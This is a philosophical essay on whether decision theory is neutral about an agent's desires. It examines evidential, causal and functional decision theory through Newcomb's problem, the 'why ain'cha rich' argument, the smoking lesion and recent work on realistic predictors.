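# Is decision theory independent of what an agent wants? The argument for choosing the decision procedure that best fulfils any desires

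## The two claims and the ideas they rest on

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, especially when it is unsure what each choice will lead to. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The theorist starts from the agent's beliefs, desires and available acts, and works out which acts are rational. Most decision theorists describe their subject as a theory of *instrumental rationality*, meaning rationality in choosing means to given ends, and leave the evaluation of those ends to other parts of philosophy.

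That division of labour gives the *independence claim* that decision theory applies to any desires and does not rank them as better or worse. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, writes that decision theory is "not concerned with the rationality of ultimate aims". He adds that many theorists think this is why it is as useful for moral decisions as for prudential ones.

Some decision theorists go further and make a *success claim*, that an agent should use the decision procedure that can be expected to fulfil its desires best, whatever those desires are. A *decision procedure* is a method that takes an agent's beliefs, desires and options and returns an act. David Gauthier proposed in 1986, as Greene recounts, that a disposition to choose in a certain way is rational if and only if its holder can expect at least as much from it as from any alternative. Christopher Meacham made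 a much weaker claim in 2010. He suggested that if the users of one theory can generally expect to end up richer than the users of another, that is a reason to favour the first, though other reasons might outweigh it.

Together the two claims yield an argument about Newcomb's problem. In this problem, an agent can take only a closed box (*one-boxing*) or take both it and an open box holding a thousand dollars (*two-boxing*). An accurate predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she expected the agent to one-box. Eight cases each bear on a particular step of the argument.

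1. **Decision theory concerns means to given ends.** Four cases test this premise: people whose desires look irrational (Future Tuesdays and Maurice's holidays), an agent who desires whatever she believes to be good, the Allais gambles, where common attitudes to risk break one of the theory's axioms, and an agent who wants to decide in a particular way.
2. **The test of a theory of means is how well it serves ends.** Newcomb's problem puts this to work, since one-boxers end up richer and the dispute is over whether their riches count in their favour. A version in which the prize is moral good shows whether anything changes when the ends are not selfish.
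3. **So one should use the procedure that serves one's ends best.** Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes test this step, because there the best procedure has the agent give up money after it can see what it has gained. So does the choice of a procedure for an agent one builds, since the best procedure to install need not be the standard of rational action.
4. **In Newcomb's problem that procedure one-boxes.** Newcomb's problem tests this too, because the answer depends on what one counts as an effect of the procedure.

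The conclusion is that an agent should take one box, whatever it wants the money for.

Greene infers something like the second premise from the first, linking them with the word "accordingly". On this attractive view, ultimate aims are not the decision theorist's business, so the theorist works like an engineer when inventing decision theories and like a scientist when testing how well they work. But neutrality about ends does not by itself favour one-boxing, because the best-known theory on which the agent takes both boxes is just as neutral. Any force the argument has must come from its second and third steps.

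### Hume on reason and desire

The independence claim goes back to David Hume, who argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reason alone never moves anybody to act. We use reason to discover mathematical truths and what causes what. In Hume's example, a merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt and needs to know what sum will do it. If he did not care about the debt, the arithmetic would not move him to act.

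Hume then argued that reason cannot oppose a desire either. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being some way, but a desire such as thirst, on his account, represents nothing and so cannot be false. Hume allowed people to call a desire unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person acting on it chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, the mistake is in the person's judgment rather than the desire. For example, someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop longing for it when he learns that it isn't.

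Hume thought that a preference involving no such mistake is not contrary to reason. This holds even for someone who prefers "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger." It also holds for someone who chooses their own total ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness, or who prefers what they admit is their own lesser good to the greater. So Hume was not defending selfishness, since on his view reason does not require even prudence.

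The modern *Humean view* adds that desires can be inconsistent with one another, although no single desire is irrational in itself. Neither of Hume's two mistakes is a conflict between desires. The demand for consistency came from the mathematics of gambling.

### Utility and the consistency axioms

Early decision theorists chose the agent's end themselves. Lara Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces the formal theory to Blaise Pascal's letters to Pierre Fermat about how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game. Pascal valued a gamble at its expected payoff in money, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with the satisfaction it brings, which grows more slowly as a person gets richer, but he used the same formula for everyone, the logarithm of total wealth. The independence claim became plausible only when theorists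 let each agent's own preferences determine the values assigned to outcomes.

Those numbers are called *utilities*, and an agent's utility for an outcome represents how strongly the agent wants it. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology*, an online essay, gives the simple example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk when there is a 20 per cent chance of rain.

| | No rain (80%) | Rain (20%) | Expected utility |
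|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 10 | −5 | 7.0 |
| Take the umbrella | 8 | 2 | 6.8 |

The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, and taking it has an expected utility of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, so the walker should leave it at home. If the chance of rain were above two in nine, about 22 per cent, the walker should take it.

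These figures can be measured by a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) credits to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. We give the best and worst outcomes any two numbers, here 10 and −5, and then find the gamble between them that the walker considers exactly as good as a dry walk with the umbrella. If that gamble has a 13/15 chance of the best outcome and a 2/15 chance of the worst, the utility of the dry walk with the umbrella is 13/15 × 10 + 2/15 × (−5) = 8. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale, but the walker's preferences determine the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes.

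This method assumes that the walker values gambles by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 what that assumption amounts to. They proved that an agent's preferences fit the expected utility formula, for some assignment of utilities, exactly when the preferences satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
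- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does when each is one prize in a gamble that is otherwise the same. (This axiom has nothing to do with the independence claim except the name.)

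Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage showed how to derive them from an agent's preferences among acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. If those preferences satisfy his axioms, one can recover from them both a single set of probabilities, which represents the agent's beliefs, and a set of utilities. His best-known axiom, the Sure-Thing Principle, is related to the independence axiom. Under this principle, an agent comparing two acts should ignore the states in which both have the same outcome.

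None of these axioms refers to what the outcomes are. Somebody who would rather see the world destroyed than suffer a scratched finger can satisfy all of them. Buchak compares them to the axioms of logic, which let us check whether a person's beliefs are consistent without asking whether they are reasonable. The usual argument for transitivity doesn't assume that a person's desires are reasonable either. Suppose that a woman likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. She starts with A, trades it for B, trades B for C, and then pays a small sum to get A back. She now has what she started with, minus the money, so she is worse off by her own standards.

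Consistency may still differ from choosing good means. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, there are many ways of being consistent, and surely not all of them amount to preferring the means to one's own true ends. Some theorists hold that utilities merely summarise consistent preferences. On this view, an agent with consistent preferences automatically maximises expected utility, so the success claim adds little further advice. Comparing procedures by how well they fulfil desires requires desires that stay the same whichever procedure the agent uses. Morris and Ripstein argue similarly in *Practical Reason and Preference* that any theory meant to give advice has to define preferences independently of the choices it evaluates.

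Utility can reflect concern for others as well as self-interest, though this is easy to miss because textbook examples so often involve money. Morris and Ripstein explain that the interests in the theory are always the interests of a self, but need not be interests *in* oneself. Parents who want to protect their children have utilities, and so do people who want fair institutions. Suppose the walker is delivering library books to housebound neighbours and cares only about keeping the books dry and arriving in good time. The table might contain the same four numbers, and the arithmetic would not change. Moral features of an act can count too, since the theorist may describe an outcome as one in which the agent has told a lie.

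The axioms exclude no moral aim for its subject matter, but the continuity axiom does exclude aims that allow no trade-offs. Someone might hold that killing an innocent person is worse than any amount of any other harm, so that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for a lesser good. For this person, the kind of gamble that continuity requires does not exist. Applied strictly, this attitude would also rule out nearly everything anyone does, because nearly every act carries some tiny chance of killing somebody.

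### Evidential, causal and functional decision theory

In the umbrella example the chance of rain is the same whatever the walker does, but often the probabilities depend on the act. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Whether she passes or fails, she will have had more fun if she doesn't study, so a table with fixed probabilities would favour not studying. But she is 90 per cent confident of passing if she studies and only 20 per cent confident if she doesn't. If she studies, passing has a utility of 1 and failing −8. If she doesn't, passing has a utility of 5 and failing −2. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying −0.6, so she should study.

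Everyone agrees that the probabilities must vary with the act in a case like this. The disagreement is over which probabilities to use. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the theory that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news about the outcome. It goes back to Richard Jeffrey's work of 1965, and its formula for the value of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × u(Sᵢ & A)

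Here the Sᵢ are the possible states of the world, u(Sᵢ & A) is the utility of doing A in state Sᵢ, and P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of that state given that the agent does A. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the theory that one should choose the act expected to cause the best outcome. In the version that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, the formula is

EU(A) = Σ P(A □→ Sᵢ) × u(Sᵢ & A)

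Only the probability term changes. P(A □→ Sᵢ) is the probability that state Sᵢ would obtain if the agent *were* to do A, with the past held fixed.

For the student, the two formulas give the same result, because studying is evidence of passing and also helps to cause it. They can differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. People who visit the doctor are more likely than others to have a serious illness, but it would be silly to stay away for that reason. Defenders of EDT reply that patients already know their symptoms, so the visit gives them no further evidence, and this seems right in this case. On the standard treatment of Newcomb's problem, however, the choice remains evidence of what the predictor expected. An agent who follows EDT takes one box, and an agent who follows CDT takes both.

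Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third theory, *functional decision theory* (FDT). Under FDT, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure.

### Judging an act and judging a procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares judge how well a theory serves an agent's desires by the average utility its users can expect if they face a dilemma repeatedly. Greene compares such a test to a drug trial, in which the researcher varies one thing, holds fixed whatever that thing does not affect, and records the results. In Newcomb's problem, a tester could vary either of two things.

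Suppose a trial varies the act. The predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, so two-boxing always yields an extra thousand dollars. Now suppose a trial varies the decision theory that the agent uses, starting from a time before the prediction. The contents of the box then vary too, because the predictor's forecast depends on how the agent decides. Agents whose theories favour one-boxing tend to get a million dollars, while those whose theories favour two-boxing tend to get a thousand. Both trials measure causes and effects, and both results are correct. Greene concludes that the disagreement over Newcomb's problem is about what to vary, and that expected utility is a distraction.

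He varies the theory because it would be odd for rationality to be a handicap. If agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the ones who tend to do best are presumably the most rational. But he accepts that someone who cares only about the effects of acts can consistently reply that rational agents sometimes end up worse off.

Greene also sets conditions for a fair trial of decision theories. The agents must have accurate beliefs and unlimited powers of calculation, and their rewards must not depend on the mere fact that they hold a particular theory, so a demon who kills everyone who uses CDT is no evidence against CDT. Even under these conditions, Greene suspects that no theory does best in every problem. If he is right, the success claim has to be relative to some range of problems, and the procedure that best serves an agent's ends may depend on which problems the agent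 is likely to face.

A procedure also differs from a *criterion of rationality*, which is a statement of what makes an act rational. An agent need not use the criterion when deliberating. For example, the best shot in a tennis rally may be the one most likely to win the point, but a player who stopped to estimate likelihoods would lose, so she does better by the criterion if she relies on trained habit.

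Many philosophers treat CDT as a criterion in this sense, which lets them accept much of the argument for one-boxing without its conclusion. Adopting a procedure is itself an act with effects. A causal decision theorist who learns of the predictor before it makes its prediction can agree that she should become a one-boxer, since doing so will cause the predictor to fill the box. She can still hold that once the box is full or empty, it is irrational to leave the thousand dollars behind. She accepts the third premise as good advice about what kind of agent to become, but denies that it implies anything about which acts are rational.

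The argument therefore needs a principle to connect the two, and Gauthier supplied one. He began with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. People who are disposed to cooperate with others of the same disposition can avoid this result. Morris and Ripstein describe Gauthier's main step as applying the ordinary theory of rational choice to dispositions as well as to single acts. He held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it afterwards. Causal decision theorists reject that principle, and Gauthier himself later weakened it. According to Greene, by 1993 he held that following through on a plan is rational only if it leaves the agent better off than never having committed to the plan.

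## Newcomb's problem and the agents who end up richer

The gap between a good disposition and a rational act matters most in Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. Nozick asked readers to imagine a being whose predictions they have enormous confidence in, partly because it has often been right about other people in the same situation. One box holds $1,000 whatever the being predicted, and the other holds $1,000,000 only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone (one-boxing) rather than both. The being filled the boxes before the agent started to choose, so nothing the agent does now can change the contents.

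Schmidtz and Wright point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's version. Later writers usually let the agent see the thousand dollars, which makes the story easier to tell and doesn't affect the choice.

### The two calculations

The four possible outcomes are these.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
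| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, the lower figure is $1,000 more than the upper one. An act that does better than another in every possible state *dominates* it, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing. CDT also recommends two-boxing. Suppose the agent thinks the million is in the box with probability *p*. Her choice doesn't causally affect what is in the box, so CDT uses the same *p* for both acts. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is.

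An agent who follows EDT uses the probability of each prediction *given* her choice. Let R be the predictor's accuracy, and suppose it is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two. Then the expected values are

- One-boxing: R × 1,000,000
- Two-boxing: 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. If R is the predictor's accuracy, the two are equal when 2,000,000 × R = 1,001,000, so one-boxing is worth more whenever R is above 0.5005, which is barely better than chance.

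Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the being were right only 60 per cent of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks he was wrong and that many people would still take one. Those who accept the evidential calculation have no reason to switch at 60 per cent, since it gives an expected $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for two. Some one-boxers think that a perfectly reliable predictor settles the matter in their favour, because the agent is then choosing between a million dollars and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* rejects this argument on the ground that someone who takes one box and gets a million would still have had $1,000 more if she had taken both.

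Dominance reasoning can go badly wrong when the act affects the state, as it did for the student deciding whether to study. One-boxers can say that the table above hides a similar connection between act and state. Schmidtz and Wright show that one can redraw it with the columns "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 if the predictor is correct and nothing if it is mistaken, while two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither act dominates.

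Nozick chose between such tables by asking whether the act *influences* the state. He imagined a man who knows that his father was one of two men, one of whom died of a heritable disease genetically linked to a taste for academic life. The son would like to be an academic, but choosing sport instead would be evidence that he had the healthy father. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, since nothing the son does now can affect who his father was. This seems right, and two-boxers think the same reasoning applies to the closed box.

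The two-boxer does need to be very sure that her choice has no influence on what is in the box. Suppose she gives probability *c* to the hypothesis that her choice determines the contents. If the hypothesis is true, one-boxing gains her $999,000, and if it is false, one-boxing costs her $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is 999,000 × *c* − 1,000 × (1 − *c*), so a causal decision theorist should take one box whenever *c* is above 0.001. Schmidtz and Wright agree in general terms. They would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no influence, and one box if they couldn't rule it out.

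### Other prizes

Now suppose that the boxes contain doses of a vaccine, each of which will save one life. The open box has a thousand doses and the closed box has a million or none. The agent wants to save as many people as possible and doesn't care about money. At 90 per cent accuracy, the evidential calculation gives 900,000 expected lives saved for taking one box and 101,000 for taking two, and it still favours one box whenever R is above 0.5005. Taking both boxes still saves a thousand more people than taking only the closed box, whatever the predictor did. The figures would be the same if the boxes contained acres of rainforest or copies of the agent's own novel, and the agent wanted as many of those as possible.

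This happens because the calculations use only the relative sizes of the prizes. If the small prize is worth *a* to the agent and the large one is worth *b*, two-boxing dominates so long as *a* is above zero and still adds to the large prize when the agent gets both. The evidential calculation favours one-boxing when

R > ½ × (1 + *a*/*b*)

The ratio can change with an agent's desires. Most people would not find a million dollars a thousand times as good as a thousand dollars. But Neal notes that if the large prize is only ten times as good, any accuracy above 0.55 is enough. He assumes that utility is proportional to money only for convenience, since one can always adjust the sums.

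In this sense Newcomb's problem is independent of what the agent wants, and the independence helps neither side.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers need a further argument, and they usually point out that they end up richer. Lewis, a two-boxer, put their taunt this way in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981): "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

The argument behind the taunt is that both players want only money and can work out beforehand that one-boxers will get far more of it. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the argument as a conversation after a game show between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Chloe protests that she might have won $1,001,000. Erica answers that one should look at what people would make on average if they faced the choice many times, since that average approaches the expected value. Over many games, Erica would average about $900,000 a game and Chloe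 about $101,000. Chloe's poverty is therefore predictable, so she can't blame it on bad luck.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-developed FDT, gave the argument its most general form in a 2008 blog post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, where he wrote that "Rational agents should WIN". By winning he meant achieving whatever the agent values, selfish or not. An agent whose utility function includes other people's happiness wins by making them happy, and one that cares about what happens in a million years wins by making that go well.

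He also held that an agent should never change its utility function to rescue a theory. Some theorists argue that utilities must have an upper limit, because an agent with unlimited utilities will accept a series of bets that is sure to lose. Yudkowsky replied that he values longer life without limit, and that if a theory makes someone with that desire lose, the theory must be rejected. He was combining the independence claim with the success claim, since he treated the desires as fixed and only the decision procedure as open to revision.

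Yudkowsky raised the stakes of Newcomb's problem to make readers less attached to two-boxing. In his version, an asteroid is heading for Earth. The open box contains a deflector that works 10 per cent of the time, and the closed box may contain one that always works. He asks whether readers wouldn't *want* one-boxing to be the reasonable choice.

I doubt that many causal decision theorists would move an inch, and by Yudkowsky's own principles they shouldn't. Someone who thinks that the contents of the box are beyond her influence, and who desperately wants to save the Earth, has an excellent reason not to leave a working deflector on the table. Raising the stakes makes both sides care more without giving either of them a new argument. (The example also differs slightly from the original. If the closed box is full, the second deflector adds nothing, so two-boxing ties with one-boxing in that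 state. One-boxing then does better on the evidential calculation when R is above about 0.526.)

### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

Lewis answered the taunt by saying that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the box that could have held it was already empty when they chose. In his view, they are poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He was following Gibbard and Harper, who had concluded that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded".

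Taken literally, this is false. Yudkowsky imagines a being that rewards people who choose by listing their options in English and picking the last one alphabetically, and that gives nothing to people who make the same choice for some other reason. That being would be rewarding a way of thinking. Newcomb's predictor instead puts the million in the box for anyone it expects to one-box, whether they do so out of superstition or because of a worked-out theory. Greene makes the same point and adds that a predictor who really looked for irrationality would create a very different problem.

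Greene reads Lewis, Gibbard and Harper more charitably, as meaning that the predictor rewards a certain choice, which happens to be irrational. That is consistent, but it assumes that two-boxing is rational, which the one-boxer denies. So the reply can't show that two-boxers are right, though it can explain why they are poor if they are.

Lewis asked whether one-boxers must also admit that a predictor could make rational people poor, and he concluded that they needn't. Suppose the predictor instead leaves a million only for people it expects to make the choice that is irrational by the standard of EDT, whichever that is, and it tells everyone so.

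- Suppose that choice is one-boxing. Then one-boxers nearly always find a million and two-boxers nearly always find an empty box. But that makes one-boxing the better choice by the standard of EDT.
- Suppose it is two-boxing. Then two-boxers find the million, and two-boxing is the better choice by that standard.
- Suppose the two acts are equally good. Then neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves a million, and two-boxing is better by $1,000.

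Every case contradicts itself, so no predictor could run this game with people who know its rules. Lewis called the result a standoff, because two-boxers can consistently think that their poverty proves nothing, while one-boxers can just as consistently think it proves a great deal. *Richness and rationality* (Bales 2018) also defends the view that the argument from success does not settle whether CDT is correct.

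EDT comes out of this so well because, in a single choice, it tells an agent to maximise exactly what she can expect to have, given that she chooses a certain act. If we measure success by that quantity, EDT can hardly lose, except when there is more than one choice. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, describes a sequence of choices in which people who follow EDT predictably do worse than people who follow CDT, and remarks that almost any two theories will each have cases that favour them over the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, give two scenarios in which people who follow CDT voluntarily lose money. So anyone who argues from riches has to specify which problems they mean and what they are holding fixed.

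### Equal opportunities

Two-boxers can reply that the comparison is unfair, which is a better reply than the charge of irrationality. Gallow's Chloe complains that Erica had more money in front of her. She thinks a fair test would compare how well both players do when given the same opportunities.

We can work out the results from Gallow's formulas. The columns below show how often the million is in the box, and the rows show what the player does.

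| | Million there 90% of the time (as for one-boxers) | Million there 10% of the time (as for two-boxers) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares what people actually earn, $900,000 for one-boxers and $101,000 for two-boxers. Chloe compares figures within a column and finds that two-boxing always earns $1,000 more. She thinks rational people are good at *creating* wealth out of what they have, which is different from ending up with a lot of it.

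Chloe's standard is harder to state than it looks. Gallow describes a second game, with a black door and a white door. The predictor, which is right 80 per cent of the time, puts $100 behind the door it expects the player not to take. Someone who always takes black makes $20 a game on average, and would have made $80 by taking white with the money in the same places. The reverse holds for someone who always takes white. So if an act is irrational whenever the alternative would have done better with the same opportunities, taking either door is irrational. Chloe has to revise the standard to apply to strategies that mix the two.

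*Two-boxing is irrational*, a paper replying to Lewis and to Gibbard and Harper, argues that the two-boxer's aim does not justify her choice. A one-boxer aims to get a million dollars. A committed two-boxer expects to get a thousand, and she must admit that if she one-boxes she will very probably get a million. Her only distinctive aim is to get more than she *would have got* by one-boxing. According to the paper, such an aim justifies an act only if it leads to an aim that can be stated without "would have". For instance, a businessman who wants to do better than his rival would have done, and who thinks the rival would have made a million, thereby acquires the aim of making more than a million, but the two-boxer acquires no such aim.

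I don't think this argument should convince a causal decision theorist, though it does show how odd two-boxing looks from the outside. She can say that her aim is to have as much money as possible, and that she judges whether an act serves that aim by comparing what she gets with what she would have got otherwise. In the same way, a patient takes a drug because she expects to be healthier than she would have been without it, even if people who take it are on average much sicker than people who don't.

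The philosopher James Joyce gave the most sympathetic defense of two-boxing, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes at length. Rachel takes the thousand dollars and Irene refuses it. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her, and Rachel says of course she does. But she envies only Irene's options. Given her own options, taking the money was the best Rachel could do.

Yudkowsky thinks this gets the envy wrong. The predictor rewarded Irene for the choice it expected her to make, not for her genes or upbringing, and nothing stopped Rachel from being someone who chooses like that. "Just do the act you envy", he advises. He compares Rachel to a person who jumps off a cliff and then complains that those who stayed at the top had an unfair head start. But the comparison assumes that Rachel's choice caused her loss, which she denies. Jumping causes the fall, whereas taking the thousand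 dollars doesn't cause the account to be empty. The way Rachel makes decisions might have caused that. So the dispute over fairness depends on whether we treat an agent's way of deciding as part of her circumstances or as what we are evaluating.

### Greene's experiments

Greene's experimental approach makes that choice explicit. It has three steps:

1. Describe what the agent believes about her situation, including the probabilities and what causes what.
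2. Construct a situation in which those beliefs are accurate.
3. Work out how well different acts, or different decision theories, do on average in that situation.

The second step matters because Nozick mentions only the agent's *confidence* in the being. If her confidence were misplaced, one-boxers might well end up poorer than two-boxers. So anyone who claims that one-boxers end up rich is assuming that the predictor really is good.

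Desires enter only at the third step, as the measure of how well things went. In Greene's comparison with drug trials, the researcher doesn't define what counts as a disease. The value of an outcome often comes from the agent's preferences, but Greene allows other sources too.

He applies the steps to Joyce's version of the problem. On Monday, a psychologist offers you a thousand dollars. The previous Friday, he put a million dollars in your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse the offer, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept. As in the two trials described earlier, the result depends on what the experimenter varies. If she varies the *act*, the trial starts on Monday, when Friday's deposit is already fixed, and those who accept end up richer. If she varies the *decision theory*, the trial has to start when a person can first adopt one, which in the usual story is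 before Friday, and those who refuse end up richer.

A defender of EDT could run a different study that compares people who accept with people who refuse, without holding the deposit fixed. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, the refusers would average $900,000 and the accepters $101,000. This study measures a correlation, which is all that EDT requires.

The answer can depend on when the psychologist makes his prediction. If he made it before you were born, no theory you adopt can affect it. Greene says that an experiment on such a case would test whatever produces agents, not how rational they are. So his argument for one-boxing covers only versions of the problem in which the agent's way of deciding is in place before the prediction is made.

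Being good at keeping resolutions isn't enough either. Greene discusses Edward McClennen's theory, in which an agent who sees that a plan is best resolves to follow it and later does so. If she hears about the prediction in advance, she resolves to one-box and does well. But in the usual version nobody warns her, so she has made no resolution, and she takes both boxes and finds nothing in the closed one. To do well without a warning, she would have to act as she *would have* resolved to act if she had been warned.

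### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion shows that the same experiments don't always favour EDT. If they did, we might suspect that they were just EDT in another form. In the example, Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She believes that smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a lesion tends to cause both. Smoking itself is harmless, and she would enjoy it whether or not she gets cancer.

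Schmidtz and Wright point out that this has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with freedom from cancer as the million and the pleasure of smoking as the thousand. Suppose Susan has those utilities, and 20 per cent of smokers get cancer against 5 per cent of non-smokers. If she simply puts these rates into the evidential formula, smoking is worth 0.80 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 801,000 and not smoking is worth 950,000, so she gives up smoking, just as she would take one box in Newcomb's problem.

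In the smoking lesion case, Greene's experiment gives half of a large group of people a decision theory on which they smoke and the other half a theory on which they don't. The lesion develops as it would have anyway, so both halves get cancer at the same rate. If that rate is 10 per cent, the smokers average 901,000 and the abstainers 900,000, because the abstainers give up the pleasure of smoking without lowering their risk of cancer. The result is the same if the experimenter varies the act instead of the theory, because neither affects the lesion.

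So a procedure that serves people's ends in both problems has to one-box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in this one. CDT fails in the first if we are testing theories, and EDT, applied in the simple way above, fails in the second. Defenders of EDT reply as they did about the patients who know their symptoms. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them want to, so once Susan has noticed how much she wants a cigarette, smoking one gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion. Greene thinks the force of his objection depends on whether some version of this defence is sound. If it is, EDT passes both tests. But it passes the second only because Susan's choice is no longer evidence of cancer, whereas the experiment favours smoking even if her choice is still evidence.

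The two problems differ causally, because changing how people decide changes the prediction but not the lesion. This assumes that the predictor would respond to the change, which is a stronger assumption than it seems.

### How much does the procedure affect the prediction?

In June 2026, Sjölander examined this assumption in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, using the methods that statisticians use to separate causes from correlations. He complains that decision theorists often declare one theory better than another without defining what it means for a theory to do well. He imagines a policy-maker who can get everyone to use a certain theory, perhaps through education, and defines the best theory as the one that would give the population the highest average utility.

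In his model of Newcomb's problem, the prediction can depend on the agent's background, such as her age, sex and education, and on her decision theory, which might show in her eye movements, body language or brain activity. Her act can't affect the prediction, which is made before she acts.

Let *q*₁ be the chance that the predictor expects one-boxing if the agent uses a one-boxing procedure, and *q*₂ the chance that it does so if she uses a two-boxing procedure.

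- A one-boxing procedure yields *q*₁ × 1,000,000 on average.
- A two-boxing procedure yields *q*₂ × 1,000,000 + 1,000 on average.

One-boxing therefore has the higher expected payoff if (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × 1,000,000 is more than 1,000, that is, if the one-boxing procedure raises the chance of a one-box prediction by more than 0.001. For prizes of any size, the threshold is the small prize divided by the large one.

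This looks very like the evidential condition, but that condition compares people who already one-box with people who already two-box, while Sjölander's concerns what would happen if people changed. If the predictor has accuracy R, one-boxers have a chance R of a one-box prediction and two-boxers have a chance 1 − R. The evidential difference is therefore 2R − 1, which is above 0.001 exactly when R is above 0.5005.

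The two can differ greatly. A predictor might look only at age and education, and be right 90 per cent of the time because people of different ages and educations happen to choose differently. If the policy-maker then converts everyone to one-boxing, the predictions stay the same because people's ages and educations do. The former two-boxers still find an empty box, and they also lose the thousand dollars. If the predictor read brains instead, converting people would change the predictions too. At 90 per cent accuracy before and after the change, each convert would gain $799,000 on average. Even if conversion changed the prediction for only one person in five hundred, the average gain would be $2,000, which is more than the $1,000 each convert gives up.

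Sjölander's result relies on the simplifying assumptions that the agents have correct beliefs about the population and that any two theories that lead everyone to the same act also lead to the same predictions. He also shows that a theory on which people choose at random, with the right probabilities, could sometimes beat both one-boxing and two-boxing. Neither the assumptions nor this possibility affects the main point, which is that "the predictor is accurate" can mean either that the predictor is right about people as they are or that it would still be right if they decided differently. The fourth premise of the argument for one-boxing, that the procedure which best serves one's ends takes one box, requires the second meaning, and Nozick's story doesn't specify in which sense the predictor is accurate.

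### What a real predictor would be like

Neal's paper, from August 2026, approaches the problem from the practical end. He thinks that the debate has gone on for fifty-seven years because philosophers have not asked how anyone would actually run the game. He begins with thirteen conditions for a valid Newcomb problem, which come to roughly this:

- The participants are human beings. Some of them would take one box and some would take two, and some are inclined to think carefully.
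- The predictor is part of the physical world and can't see the future. It may examine the participants, but it mustn't change how they think.
- It makes its prediction and fills the boxes before the participants sit down to deliberate. They then have plenty of time and are free to change their minds, and they keep whatever is in the boxes they take.
- It is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, and the participants have good evidence of how accurate it is.
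- Nothing else that a participant knows should change her estimate of that accuracy, whichever act she chooses.
- The participants care only about how much money they get, and only in this one game.

The last condition limits the independence from desires we found earlier. We can swap the dollars for any other prize, but a participant who wants to set an example to others, or who feels sorry for the predictor, is no longer facing Newcomb's problem.

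The condition about what else a participant knows is the hardest to meet. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out that the closed box is empty before she decides. She learns nothing new from her choice, and on either theory she should take both boxes.

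Neal shows that a predictor could meet all the conditions using only statistics. Suppose that 80 per cent of people belong to a group in which 5 per cent would one-box, and the other 20 per cent to a group in which 55 per cent would. The predictor always predicts one-boxing for the smaller group. For the larger group, it predicts one-boxing at random about 14 per cent of the time. Its predictions will then be correct for about 77 per cent of one-boxers and the same share of two-boxers. So long as the participants don't know too much about the groups and the method, the evidential calculation gives an expected payoff of $770,000 for taking one box and $231,000 for taking two.

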